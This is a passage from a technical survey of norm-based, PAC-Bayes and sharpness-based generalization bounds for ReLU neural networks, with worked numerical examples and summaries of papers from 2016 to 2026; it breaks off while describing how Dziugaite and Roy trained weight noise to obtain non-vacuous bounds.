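The product of the matrices' norms cannot be replaced by the norm of the product of the matrices, which can be zero even when the network's output is not. For example, a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units with incoming weights 1 and −1, and outgoing weights of 1 computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, but the product of its two matrices is 1 − 1 = 0.

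It matters whether one limits the product of the layers' norms or their sum, because a limited sum can still allow a large product. If the squared Frobenius norms of ten layers add up to 40, each layer can have a squared norm of 4, and the product of the squared norms is then 4^10, or about a million. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved that an exponential dependence on depth is unavoidable when the sum is limited, as in weight decay. They left open whether limiting the product could avoid it for ReLU networks.

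### The spectral margin bound

A product of Frobenius norms grows quickly in wide networks. Ten identity layers with 100 units each leave a non-negative input unchanged, but the product of their Frobenius norms is 10^10. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) replaced this product with a product of spectral norms and a correction term.

Their bound involves reference matrices N₁, …, N_d, which one has to choose without using the training data. Let ‖W‖_{2,1} be the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of W. For a ReLU network, the spectral complexity is

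R_W = (Π ‖W_i‖₂) · ( Σ (‖W_i − N_i‖_{2,1} / ‖W_i‖₂)^{2/3} )^{3/2},

where the product and the sum run over all the layers. Let L̂_γ(f) be the fraction of training examples with a margin of γ or less, h the largest width of any layer (including the input), and ‖X‖ the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network f and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

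Pr[f gives the wrong label] ≤ L̂_γ(f) + Õ( ‖X‖ R_W ln(h) / (γm) + √(ln(1/δ)/m) ).

The symbol Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. If every input has length at most B, ‖X‖ is at most B√m and the main term is at most B R_W ln(h) / (γ√m). The capacity is therefore proportional to (R_W/γ)², ignoring logarithms. The bound holds for any number of classes, with no explicit factor for that number, and one can choose γ after training.

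For the ten identity layers with all reference matrices set to zero, R_W is about 3,200 instead of 10^10. For the small network, it rises from 9.9 to 58 after the rescaling, so this measure also depends on how one writes the function.

The proof approximates each weight matrix by one from a finite list. The error in a layer's output is at most ‖W_i‖₂ times the error in its input, plus the error from approximating W_i. Each later layer can magnify the error again, which is why the spectral norms multiply. An approximate network uses one matrix from each list, so the number of approximate networks is the product of the lengths of the lists. The logarithm of this number determines the capacity and is a sum over the layers, which produces the sum in the correction term.

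Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved that the Rademacher complexity of networks with a limited product of spectral norms grows at least in proportion to that limit, which matches the upper bound's dependence on the product. They have no matching lower bound for the correction term, which depends implicitly on the network's width and depth. If all h rows of a matrix have the same length, ‖W‖_{2,1} is √h times the Frobenius norm. With zero reference matrices, each ratio in the sum is at least 1, so the correction term is at least d^{3/2}. Ignoring constants, the bound is therefore vacuous once the depth reaches the cube root of m, or about 37 layers for 50,000 images, even if the product of the spectral norms is 1.

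### Reducing the dependence on depth

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) argue in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* that some dependence on depth must be an artefact of the proofs. A ReLU network with one unit per layer computes ReLU(⟨w, x⟩) for some w (or zero, if a later weight is negative), however deep it is. A good bound for such networks should depend on the product of the norms but not on the number of layers.

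Their first improvement is a change to the layer-by-layer proof. They bound the average of e^{λS}, where S is the largest signed sum and λ is a positive number, and take the logarithm at the end. Removing a ReLU still costs a factor of 2, but d factors of 2 inside a logarithm add only d ln 2. With the best choice of λ, the Rademacher complexity is at most

(√(2d ln 2) + 1) · M₁M₂…M_d · B/√m.

For ten layers, the factor in front falls from 512 to about 4.7.

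They also proved a bound with no explicit depth at all. If the product of the Frobenius norms is at most R and the product of the spectral norms is at least Γ, the complexity is at most about

B R √(ln(R/Γ) / √m),

up to logarithmic factors. This falls only as the fourth root of m. With 10,000 examples, it is better than the √d bound only when the depth exceeds roughly 100 · ln(R/Γ). It also requires R to stay bounded as layers are added, which Golowich and colleagues call quite restrictive. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2, then R is 2^d and the exponential dependence returns.

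Limiting only the spectral norms would not be enough to remove the bound's dependence on the width h. Golowich and colleagues showed that the Rademacher complexity can then grow as √h, and the corresponding capacity as h. But this lower bound uses networks with many outputs, and a high Rademacher complexity doesn't prove that learning needs that many examples.

*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound that does not depend on width and uses the Frobenius norm for the first layer only, with spectral norms for the rest. The result it builds on shows that this can require a very large number of examples. For a matrix of any size with Frobenius norm at most B, the number of examples needed for accuracy ε is about 2^(B²/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. With B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2^100.

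### Why a Lipschitz constant isn't enough

A function has Lipschitz constant C if moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most C times that distance. ReLUs never increase distances, so the product of the spectral norms of a ReLU network's weight matrices is an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. This suggests that networks with small norms generalize because their outputs change slowly with the input.

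But the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant C is very large. A function in this class can change its score from γ to −γ only between inputs that are at least 2γ/C apart. If all the inputs in a set are at least this far from each other, then for any labeling of the set, some function in the class fits it with margin γ. For example, let C/γ = 10 and let each of the n input coordinates lie between 0 and 1. The required distance is 0.2, so six values per coordinate give a grid of 6^n inputs for which the class can fit every labeling. With ten coordinates, the grid has about 60 million inputs. Linear predictors with the same Lipschitz constant and no bias term can fit every labeling of at most ten inputs.

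In general, Neyshabur and colleagues give a capacity proportional to (C/γ)^n, where n is the number of input coordinates. This measure is useless for images, since even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) describes the same problem in terms of learning speed. If the target is known only to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the error may fall no faster than m^(−1/n), where m is the number of training examples. Halving the error then takes 2^n times as many examples.

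The norm bounds avoid this exponential because they apply to networks with particular layers and limited weights, a far smaller class than all slowly changing functions.

### Distance from initialization

A network's random initial weights can have a large norm even before training. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, and each initial weight has variance 1/1,000, the weight matrix has a Frobenius norm of about 32. It therefore makes sense to measure how far the weights move during training, for example by ‖W − W⁰‖_F, where W is the trained matrix and W⁰ is the initial one. Since W⁰ doesn't depend on the training data, a limit on this distance defines a class that can be fixed before seeing the data.

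The reference matrices in the spectral bound allow this, although the product still contains the full spectral norms. For residual networks, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky suggest using the identity matrix as the reference. In the example with ten identity layers, this choice reduces R_W from 3,200 to zero.

*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the path norm of a two-layer network, Σ |v_j| ‖w_j‖, with Σ |v_j| ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖, which uses the distance of each weight vector w_j from its initial value w_j⁰. The resulting bounds also apply to activation functions other than the ReLU. In the paper's experiments, this quantity was substantially smaller than the path norm.

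Suppose the small network started with W₁ = diag(1.5, 1). The network's ordinary path norm is 3, while the distance version is 0.5. However, the distance version lacks the path norm's invariance to rescaling. After the rescaling by 10, it rises to 0.1 × 18.5 = 1.85, unless we rescale the starting weights too.

### Noise that fits the network

PAC-Bayes bounds offer another route to the spectral norm. They apply to a randomized predictor, which here means the trained weights w plus random noise u. The complexity term is the divergence between the distribution of w + u and a prior, and more noise usually makes it smaller. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) converts this into a bound for the network without noise. If, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4, then

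L(f) ≤ L̂_γ(f) + 4√( (KL + ln(6m/δ)) / (m − 1) ),

where KL is the divergence. Networks with large spectral norms magnify noise, so they tolerate less of it and have a larger KL. With equal noise on every weight, the capacity is proportional to

B² d² h ln(dh) Φ / γ², where Φ = Π ‖W_i‖₂² · Σ ‖W_i‖_F² / ‖W_i‖₂².

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky point out that, apart from logarithmic factors, this never improves on their own bound.

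Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, allow the noise to differ between directions. They choose a sensitivity matrix A for which ‖Au‖ is at least as large as the change that noise u causes in any score on any input. They then minimize an upper bound on the divergence, which puts less noise in the directions that are more sensitive according to A. Different choices of A give different bounds, some of which match older results.

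The simplest choice treats all the weights in a layer alike and replaces the factor h ln(dh) in the 2017 bound with h². A low-rank choice replaces it with K, the number of classes, because a small change to one layer's weights can affect the K scores for a given input in at most K independent directions. For a network with d = 10 layers, h = 1,000 units per layer and K = 10 classes, the factor is about 9,200 in the 2017 bound, 1,000,000 with the simplest choice and 10 with the low-rank choice.

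The low-rank result would be a great improvement, but it depends on a strong assumption. A has to cover all inputs, and the sensitive directions usually differ between them. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that if the architecture doesn't enforce the assumed structure, the bound is valid only with the simplest choice of A. With that choice, the bound is worse than the 2017 bound for an ordinary wide network.

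The new bound is better for convolutional layers, which apply one small filter at many positions, because it uses the norm of the filter instead of the norm of the full weight matrix. If the filter wraps around at the edges, the full matrix repeats it in each of h rows, so the matrix's squared Frobenius norm is h times that of the filter.

For residual networks, ‖W_i‖₂ + 1 replaces ‖W_i‖₂ in the product. Yi and colleagues say that shortcut connections prevent exponential amplification across depth, but their formula doesn't support this in general. If each of 50 layers has spectral norm 0.1, the squared product is 1.1^100, or about 14,000. The product stays bounded as depth grows only if the norms shrink. The paper's results are purely theoretical, and all of its bounds contain a product over layers.

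### Path norms that depend on the data

The bounds so far take the norm of the trained network as given. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2026) instead derives a limit on a path norm from the training process. The result applies to two-layer ReLU networks with bias terms, trained by full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss, with bounded inputs and labels.

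Near a minimum with curvature λ, each gradient descent step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In experiments, the largest curvature of the training loss tends to rise until it is close to 2/η, a regime known as the edge of stability. Liang and colleagues assume that the largest curvature does not exceed 2/η, but they do not assume that training has converged.

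Let hidden unit k be active on inputs with ⟨w_k, x⟩ > b_k. The weighted path norm is

Σ |v_k| ‖w_k‖ g(u_k, t_k), with u_k = w_k/‖w_k‖ and t_k = b_k/‖w_k‖.

To define g, let X be a random training input, and let p be the probability that ⟨u, X⟩ > t. Compute

p² · E[⟨u, X⟩ − t | ⟨u, X⟩ > t] · √(1 + ‖E[X | ⟨u, X⟩ > t]‖²),

and do the same for the unit that is active on the other side of the boundary. The smaller of the two values is g(u, t). If all inputs have length at most r, the stability condition implies that the weighted path norm is at most

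1/η − 1/2 + (r + 1)√(2L̂(f)),

where L̂(f) is half the mean squared error. For a perfect fit with η = 0.1, the limit is 9.5.

This limit on a complexity measure follows from how the network was trained, and the older norm bounds have no such limit. But the limit constrains some units much more than others. The factor p² is 2,500 times smaller for a unit active on 1% of the inputs than for one active on half of them, so the first unit can have far larger weights. Whether the limit prevents memorization therefore depends on how easily a unit can be active on only a few examples.

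Liang and colleagues show that if the inputs lie in a mixture of k-dimensional balls, the gap shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/(2k+4)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent does not depend on the number of input coordinates, which avoids the problem with Lipschitz functions when k is small. The rate is still slow, since halving the bound takes 256 times as many examples for k = 2 and about 17 million times as many for k = 10.

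Inputs on the surface of a sphere are the worst case, because a flat boundary can separate any one input from the rest. Each hidden unit can then be active on only one training example. Liang and colleagues construct such a network, which fits any labels on m distinct inputs with at most m hidden units. For labels of ±1 and 10,000 examples, the largest curvature is at most 1.0003, so the network satisfies the stability condition for learning rates up to about 1.999, even if the labels are random.

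## Why does sharpness need to be combined with a norm?

Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, and one way to measure it is the curvature of the loss. It is appealing as a complexity measure because it avoids the products of layer norms that make norm bounds so large. But the weights of a ReLU network have no fixed scale, so a change is small only relative to the size of the weights. Sharpness therefore has to be combined with a norm that measures that size.

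### Worst-case and expected sharpness

Worst-case sharpness depends on the most damaging small perturbation. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, let each weight w_i change by at most ε(|w_i| + 1) and define the sharpness of a network with weights w as

100 × (max L̂(w + ν) − L̂(w)) / (1 + L̂(w)),

where the maximum runs over all allowed perturbations ν. After training, L̂(w) is usually close to zero, so a sharpness of 100 means that some perturbation raises the training loss by about 1.

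Expected sharpness is the average rise under random noise,

E_ν[L̂(w + ν)] − L̂(w),

where ν usually adds independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every weight.

When the weights are perturbed slightly from a minimum, the increase in training loss depends on the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A step of length r in the worst direction raises the loss by about r²/2 times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. Random noise with variance σ² in each weight raises it on average by about σ²/2 times the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues. These increases can be very different. If a network has a million weights and the loss has curvature 1,000 in one direction and none in the others, the worst step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 5, but random noise of the same length raises it by only 0.000005 on average.

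Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training set. The table shows four of the networks, with ε = 0.001. All had training accuracy above 99%.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
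| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

In every row, the sharper network does worse on new data. This pattern does not hold across rows, since the deep CIFAR-10 network trained with large batches is sharper than the shallow one but ten points more accurate. Keskar and colleagues also found that the loss around the large-batch solutions rose steeply only in a subspace with about 5% of the dimensions.

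They attribute this to the noise in small-batch gradients, which pushes the weights out of sharp minima. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) adds that this noise typically keeps the curvature below the edge of stability, which full-batch gradient descent tends to reach.

### Why flat solutions were expected to generalize

The oldest argument, from Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the 1990s, is about description length. If the loss hardly changes when each weight moves by up to 0.1, we can round the weights to multiples of 0.2. If the weights can move by only 0.001, we have to round to multiples of 0.002. The coarser grid needs about 6.6 (log₂ 100) fewer bits per weight, and a shorter description means a higher prior probability and a smaller bound on the generalization gap.

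However, the number of bits depends on the size of the weights relative to the error they tolerate. For example, there are as many multiples of 0.2 between −10 and 10 as multiples of 0.002 between −0.1 and 0.1. So even this argument needs a norm to measure the size of the weights.

Another common argument treats the test loss as a copy of the training loss, shifted sideways. Under a shift of length s, the loss at a minimum with curvature λ rises by λs²/2, so it rises less at flat minima. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) calls the assumption of a common shift unjustified, and shows that a flat minimum can have a larger generalization gap than a sharp one if the test loss has a different shape.

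### Rescaling changes sharpness but not the function

Take a network with one hidden unit, which computes w₂ReLU(w₁x), and one training example with input 1 and target 1. For positive weights the squared loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero whenever w₁w₂ = 1. At any such point, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2(w₁² + w₂²). This is 4 for the weights (1, 1) and about 200 for (10, 0.1), although both compute the same function.

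Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that this happens in ReLU networks generally. Rescaling two neighbouring layers in this way can turn any minimum with a nonzero Hessian into an equivalent network whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. Worst-case sharpness has the same problem, because if the first layer is shrunk enough, the allowed perturbations include setting it to zero, which makes the network's output constant and the loss high. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem when the perturbations are confined to a random subspace, a variant that Keskar and colleagues also used.

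Measuring flatness by volume doesn't help either. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of low loss. In the example, the region with loss below 0.01 lies between the curves w₁w₂ = 0.9 and w₁w₂ = 1.1, and its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues showed that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the region around every minimum has infinite volume unless one of the layers is entirely zero. All of these minima are therefore equally flat by this measure.

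These results prove that a sharp network can generalize well, but not that a very flat one can generalize badly, because rescaling can't reduce sharpness below some minimum. In the example, the sharpness 2(w₁² + w₂²) is never below 4 when w₁w₂ = 1. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) makes this point about two-layer networks in general.

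### Sharpness on true and random labels

Neyshabur and colleagues trained standard VGG convolutional networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. They then measured worst-case sharpness with ε = 0.0005, without any artificial rescaling. Training on random labels produced sharper networks than training on true labels when the networks were larger, as one would hope, but less sharp ones when they were smaller.

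A sharpness limit loose enough to include the smaller networks trained on true labels would therefore also include the ones that memorized random labels. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that sharpness alone does not control capacity, and used PAC-Bayes theory to find what to combine it with.

### Deriving the PAC-Bayes bound

As in the PAC-Bayes bound of the previous section, let P be a prior chosen without using the training data, and let Q be the distribution of w + ν, the trained weights plus noise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of log(q/p) over weights drawn from Q, where q and p are the densities of Q and P.

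The main step is the change-of-measure inequality, which *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) attributes to Donsker and Varadhan. For any function φ of the weights,

E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^φ].

To see why, we can move the divergence to the left side, which then equals the average under Q of ln(e^φ · P/Q). The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the left side is at most ln E_Q[e^φ · P/Q], which equals ln E_P[e^φ].

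For losses between 0 and 1, let φ(w) = 2m(L(w) − L̂(w))². For a single fixed weight vector, the training error is an average of m independent losses and is rarely far from the true risk. A result that Maurer (2013) proved in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* implies that the average of e^φ over training sets is then at most 2√m. The prior doesn't depend on the training set, so E_P[e^φ] has the same limit on average. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, E_P[e^φ] is at most 2√m/δ, and

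E_Q[(L(w) − L̂(w))²] ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m.

The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

E_Q[L(w)] ≤ E_Q[L̂(w)] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m ).

The only step that can fail is Markov's inequality, which involves P but not Q. The bound therefore holds for every Q at once, including one chosen after training. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the change of measure replaces dividing the failure probability among a countable list of predictors, and that it also works for uncountably many.

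### From a hard budget to a prior

A fixed restricted class is a special case of a prior, one that puts a hard limit on complexity. If P is uniform over a class of N predictors, choosing any one of them gives a divergence of ln N, and choosing anything outside the class gives an infinite divergence. A Gaussian prior centred at zero instead allows every weight vector, with a divergence that grows with the vector's norm, so the norm needs no fixed limit.

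A Gaussian prior assigns probability zero to any single weight vector, so a posterior concentrated on one vector has infinite divergence from the prior. Adding noise to the weights makes the divergence finite, but the guarantee then covers a randomized predictor that draws new noise for each prediction. It bounds the average risk of the noisy networks, not the risk of the trained network.

One way to close this difference is to require, as before, that the noise rarely change any score by more than a quarter of the margin. Bounds designed for training methods that seek flat solutions often make an assumption instead. The theorems in *ASAM* (2021) and *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) both assume that adding noise doesn't lower the true risk on average. This is plausible for a well-trained network, but one can't verify it from the training set.

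### The trade-off between sharpness and norm

Let the prior be Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ² for each weight, and let the noise have the same variance. At the point w + ν, the logarithm of Q's density divided by P's is

(‖w + ν‖² − ‖ν‖²) / 2σ² = (‖w‖² + 2⟨w, ν⟩) / 2σ².

The term with ν averages to zero, so the divergence is ‖w‖²/2σ². Writing the average training error of the noisy networks as L̂(w) plus the expected sharpness gives

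E_ν[L(w + ν)] ≤ L̂(w) + expected sharpness + √( (‖w‖²/2σ² + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m ).

Neyshabur and colleagues use a looser version, in which the last term is 4√((‖w‖²/2σ² + ln(2m/δ)) / m).

Suppose ‖w‖ = 10, m = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, and the Hessian of the training loss has trace 5 and stays roughly constant over the range of the noise. The expected sharpness is then about 2.5σ².

| σ | Divergence | Penalty | Expected sharpness | Sharpness plus penalty | Looser penalty |
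|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20,000 | 0.45 | 0.006 | 0.45 | 2.53 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.22 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 1.27 |
| 0.2 | 1,250 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 313 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

More noise lowers the penalty but raises the sharpness. Of these values, σ = 0.2 gives the best bound. To choose σ after training, one can fix the four values in advance and divide δ among them, which adds only ln 4 (about 1.4) to the divergence. At σ = 0.1, the looser penalty exceeds 1 and makes the bound vacuous, while the tighter penalty gives a bound of about 0.25 for a network with no training error.

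Ignoring the logarithm, one can find the best σ by calculus. The sum of sharpness and penalty is then

1.5 × (trace × ‖w‖² / 4m)^{1/3},

which is about 0.20 in the example. The bound depends on the product of the trace and the squared norm. A network with a Hessian trace 100 times as large gets the same bound if its weight vector is a tenth as long.

The number of weights k doesn't appear in the divergence, but it affects the sharpness because every weight receives noise, which gives the noise vector a length of about σ√k. For small Inception, which has 1.65 million weights, σ = 0.1 gives noise of length 128, which would almost certainly destroy a network whose weight vector has length 10. If the noise is only as long as the weight vector, the divergence is k/2, or about 825,000, and the penalty is 2.9.

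Choosing the prior's variance separately from the noise lowers the divergence to (k/2) ln(1 + ‖w‖²/kσ²). *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) uses essentially this term to justify a method that trains for low worst-case sharpness. In the Inception example, the separate variance reduces the penalty from 2.9 to 2.4, but the bound is still vacuous. Useful guarantees for real networks require either fitting the noise and prior to the network or using compression.

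Neyshabur and colleagues varied the noise and plotted expected sharpness against divergence for each network, without trying to make the values small. At a fixed expected sharpness such as 0.05, networks trained on random labels had higher norms than those trained on true labels, and the difference grew with the size of the training set. The two quantities together therefore separated cases that could not be distinguished by sharpness alone. However, the noise on each weight depended on its trained value, and the formula for the divergence requires a prior with matching variances. This prior depends on the training data, so the plotted quantity is a complexity measure inspired by the bound, not a strict guarantee.

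In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also keep the two quantities separate. They find that sharpness under fairly large perturbations is often much more informative than curvature at the minimum.

### What makes a deep network sharp

For a linear predictor, sharpness depends only on the norm. In a deep network, it also depends on how the layers interact, so two networks with the same norm can differ greatly in sharpness. Neyshabur and colleagues proved a bound on expected sharpness that holds when neighbouring layers do not nearly cancel each other, small perturbations do not switch many units on or off, and no unit has much larger weights than the rest of its layer. All three conditions held in a trained ten-layer network with 1,000 units per layer.

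The resulting generalization bound grows only linearly with depth, whereas the norm bounds contain a product over layers. However, this bound depends on the number of weights. With the measured constants, σ = 1 and 60,000 training images, its square-root term alone is about 2,000 for this network.

### Removing rescaling from the divergence

Adding a norm doesn't remove the problem that Dinh and colleagues found. In the example with one hidden unit and σ = 0.1, the divergence at the weights (1, 1) is 2/0.02, or 100. If we rescale the weights to (10, 0.1) and rescale their noise in the same way, the noisy networks compute the same functions. The expected sharpness is therefore unchanged, but the divergence from the original prior rises to about 5,050.

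Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, remove this effect from the divergence. The loss depends only on the function a network computes, so the change-of-measure step still works if one first merges weight settings that differ only by rescaling, for instance by replacing the weights with their signs and their products along each path. By the data processing inequality, merging outcomes never increases the divergence between two distributions, so the new bound is never worse than the old one.

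The merged divergence is hard to compute because it involves distributions of products of Gaussian weights. Rouchouse and colleagues therefore use an upper bound on it, which is the smallest divergence that can be reached by rescaling the units of P and Q. This upper bound remains valid even if the rescaling of the prior depends on the training data, because the merged divergence is the same for every rescaling. They give an algorithm that converges to this smallest divergence.

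In experiments with fully connected networks on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the method typically reduced the divergence to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half, which made some vacuous bounds informative. However, it corrects for only one kind of redundancy. Different weights can compute the same function in other ways, for example when two hidden units cancel each other.

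Other work instead makes the sharpness itself invariant to rescaling. *ASAM* does this by scaling the perturbation to the size of the weights, but its bound still contains a term that rises with ‖w‖². *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much the network's predictions change with the weights. Its bound gets worse as the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix approaches zero. In a ReLU network with a hidden layer, that eigenvalue is exactly zero because rescaling changes the weights but not the predictions. The bound therefore can't apply to these networks without modification.

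### Can the flattest solutions still fail?

With the cross-entropy loss, a network can become flat by becoming overconfident. Once every training example has a very large margin, small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* proves that arbitrarily flat two-layer networks can fit any choice of labels. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent didn't reach such solutions when the training set was large. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, flatness does imply generalization in some regions of the data.

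Making a network more confident by scaling up its weights does not improve the PAC-Bayes bound with the zero-one loss. In a network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by 10 leaves the predicted labels unchanged, and the noise can also be ten times as large. The ratio ‖w‖/σ then stays the same, and so does the bound, provided the priors fixed in advance include the wider one.

Flat minima can generalize poorly even when the loss is convex and so has only one valley. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) constructs a case with m training examples, each a list of 2^m random zeros and ones, one for each weight except a single extra weight. A one means the example penalizes the corresponding weight. There is about a 63% chance that some weight goes unpenalized in the whole training set, although about half of all new examples penalize it. The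 learner can set this weight to 1 without raising the training loss.

Schliserman and colleagues adjust the loss so that it is zero within a distance ρ of this bad solution. For ρ = 0.1, the bad solution's true risk is about 0.20. Another solution uses only the extra weight, set to exactly ρ. Its true risk is zero, but it is a sharp minimum because the loss on every example rises once the weight exceeds ρ.

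This doesn't contradict the PAC-Bayes bound. With ten examples, the model has 1,025 weights, so Gaussian noise of length 0.1 has a variance of only 0.01/1,025 per weight. The bad solution has norm 1, which makes its divergence about 51,000, far too large for the bound to be useful with ten examples. The solution is flat within a small distance, but that distance is too small given its norm and the number of weights.

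Schliserman and colleagues also prove that gradient descent on the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights can reach a flat solution with high risk, in a setting where ordinary gradient descent generalizes optimally. They caution that this worst-case result uses particular step sizes and exponentially many weights, and doesn't mean that methods that seek flatness usually do worse.

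Whether flatness implies generalization in neural networks depends on the data. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, proved that it does for some two-layer ReLU networks, but found others for which some of the flattest solutions fail to generalize. Methods that minimize sharpness still generalized in some of these latter cases, so flatness alone can't explain their success. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, add that some functions need sharper solutions. In their synthetic tasks, a tighter decision boundary increased sharpness even when the network generalized perfectly.

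*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that flatness can imply good generalization in two-layer networks without bias terms. The inputs are Gaussian, the labels depend on only a few directions of the input, and the number of examples n equals the number of input coordinates. For ReLU units, a class of networks that fit the training data perfectly but generalize badly has a Hessian trace at least about √n times the smallest possible, however one rescales the weights. With 10,000 examples, this factor is about 100. If the labels also have little noise and the network can approximate the target well, every perfect fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has a low true risk. This guarantee does not cover fits that are flat only by some fixed standard.

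Their calculation also connects sharpness to the norms of the previous section. The smallest trace that can be reached by rescaling the hidden units of a ReLU network is proportional to √n · Σ |v_j| ‖w_j‖, where w_j and v_j are again the incoming and outgoing weights of unit j. This sum is the path norm that weight decay penalizes in two-layer networks, so in this setting sharpness is itself a norm once the effect of rescaling is removed.

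## Can these bounds certify a low error for networks in use?

A PAC-Bayes bound with equal noise on every weight gives no useful guarantee for a network the size of small Inception. But researchers have obtained informative bounds for networks of that size and much larger ones by fitting the noise to each weight, learning the prior from part of the data, or compressing the network. Most of these bounds hold only for a modified version of the network, which can have a much higher error than the original.

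A bound is non-vacuous if it is lower than the error rate of random guessing. That rate is 90% for ten equally common classes and 99.9% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A guarantee that a network mislabels at most 93.5% of ImageNet photographs is therefore non-vacuous, but it is too weak to be useful in practice.

### The description-length bound

Suppose we choose a code before seeing the training data. The code represents each predictor as a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. If we flip a coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular string of b bits is 2^−b. One sequence of flips can't produce two of the strings, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 and can serve as a prior over the predictors.

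The earlier bound for a prior over predictors then applies with P(f) = 2^−b. It rests on Hoeffding's inequality, by which the gap of a single predictor fixed in advance exceeds t with probability at most e^(−2mt²). With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor f that has a code satisfies

L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

The complexity measure μ(f) is the code length b. With b = 8,000 bits (1,000 bytes), m = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is about 0.22.

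A tighter bound holds if the predictor makes no training errors. A predictor with true risk L labels all m examples correctly with probability (1 − L)^m. Setting this equal to the predictor's share of the failure probability, 2^−b·δ, gives an upper bound on L of 1 − e^(−(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m), or 8.8% in the same example. Similar inequalities cover small but nonzero training errors, and many of the image-classification results below use one of them.

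The architecture and the random seed add nothing to the code length if they are fixed in advance, but the code has to include any setting chosen after looking at the results. Even so, for a network that fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the simple formula gives an error bound below 90% only if the code is shorter than about 117,000 bits. For Small Inception, which has 1.65 million weights, that is only 0.07 bits per weight. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels almost always needs a longer code, about 166,000 bits, because anyone with the images could use the network to recover the labels.

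### Fitting the noise to the network

In 2001, Langford and Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units. They measured how far each weight could move before the training error rose by about one percentage point, and set the noise on that weight accordingly. This method doesn't work for large networks, where most weights individually have almost no effect.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained the noise instead. They first trained networks by stochastic gradient descent on a version of MNIST with only two classes. Starting from the trained weights, they then adjusted the mean and variance of every weight to minimize

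average loss of the noisy networks + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / 2(m − 1) ).

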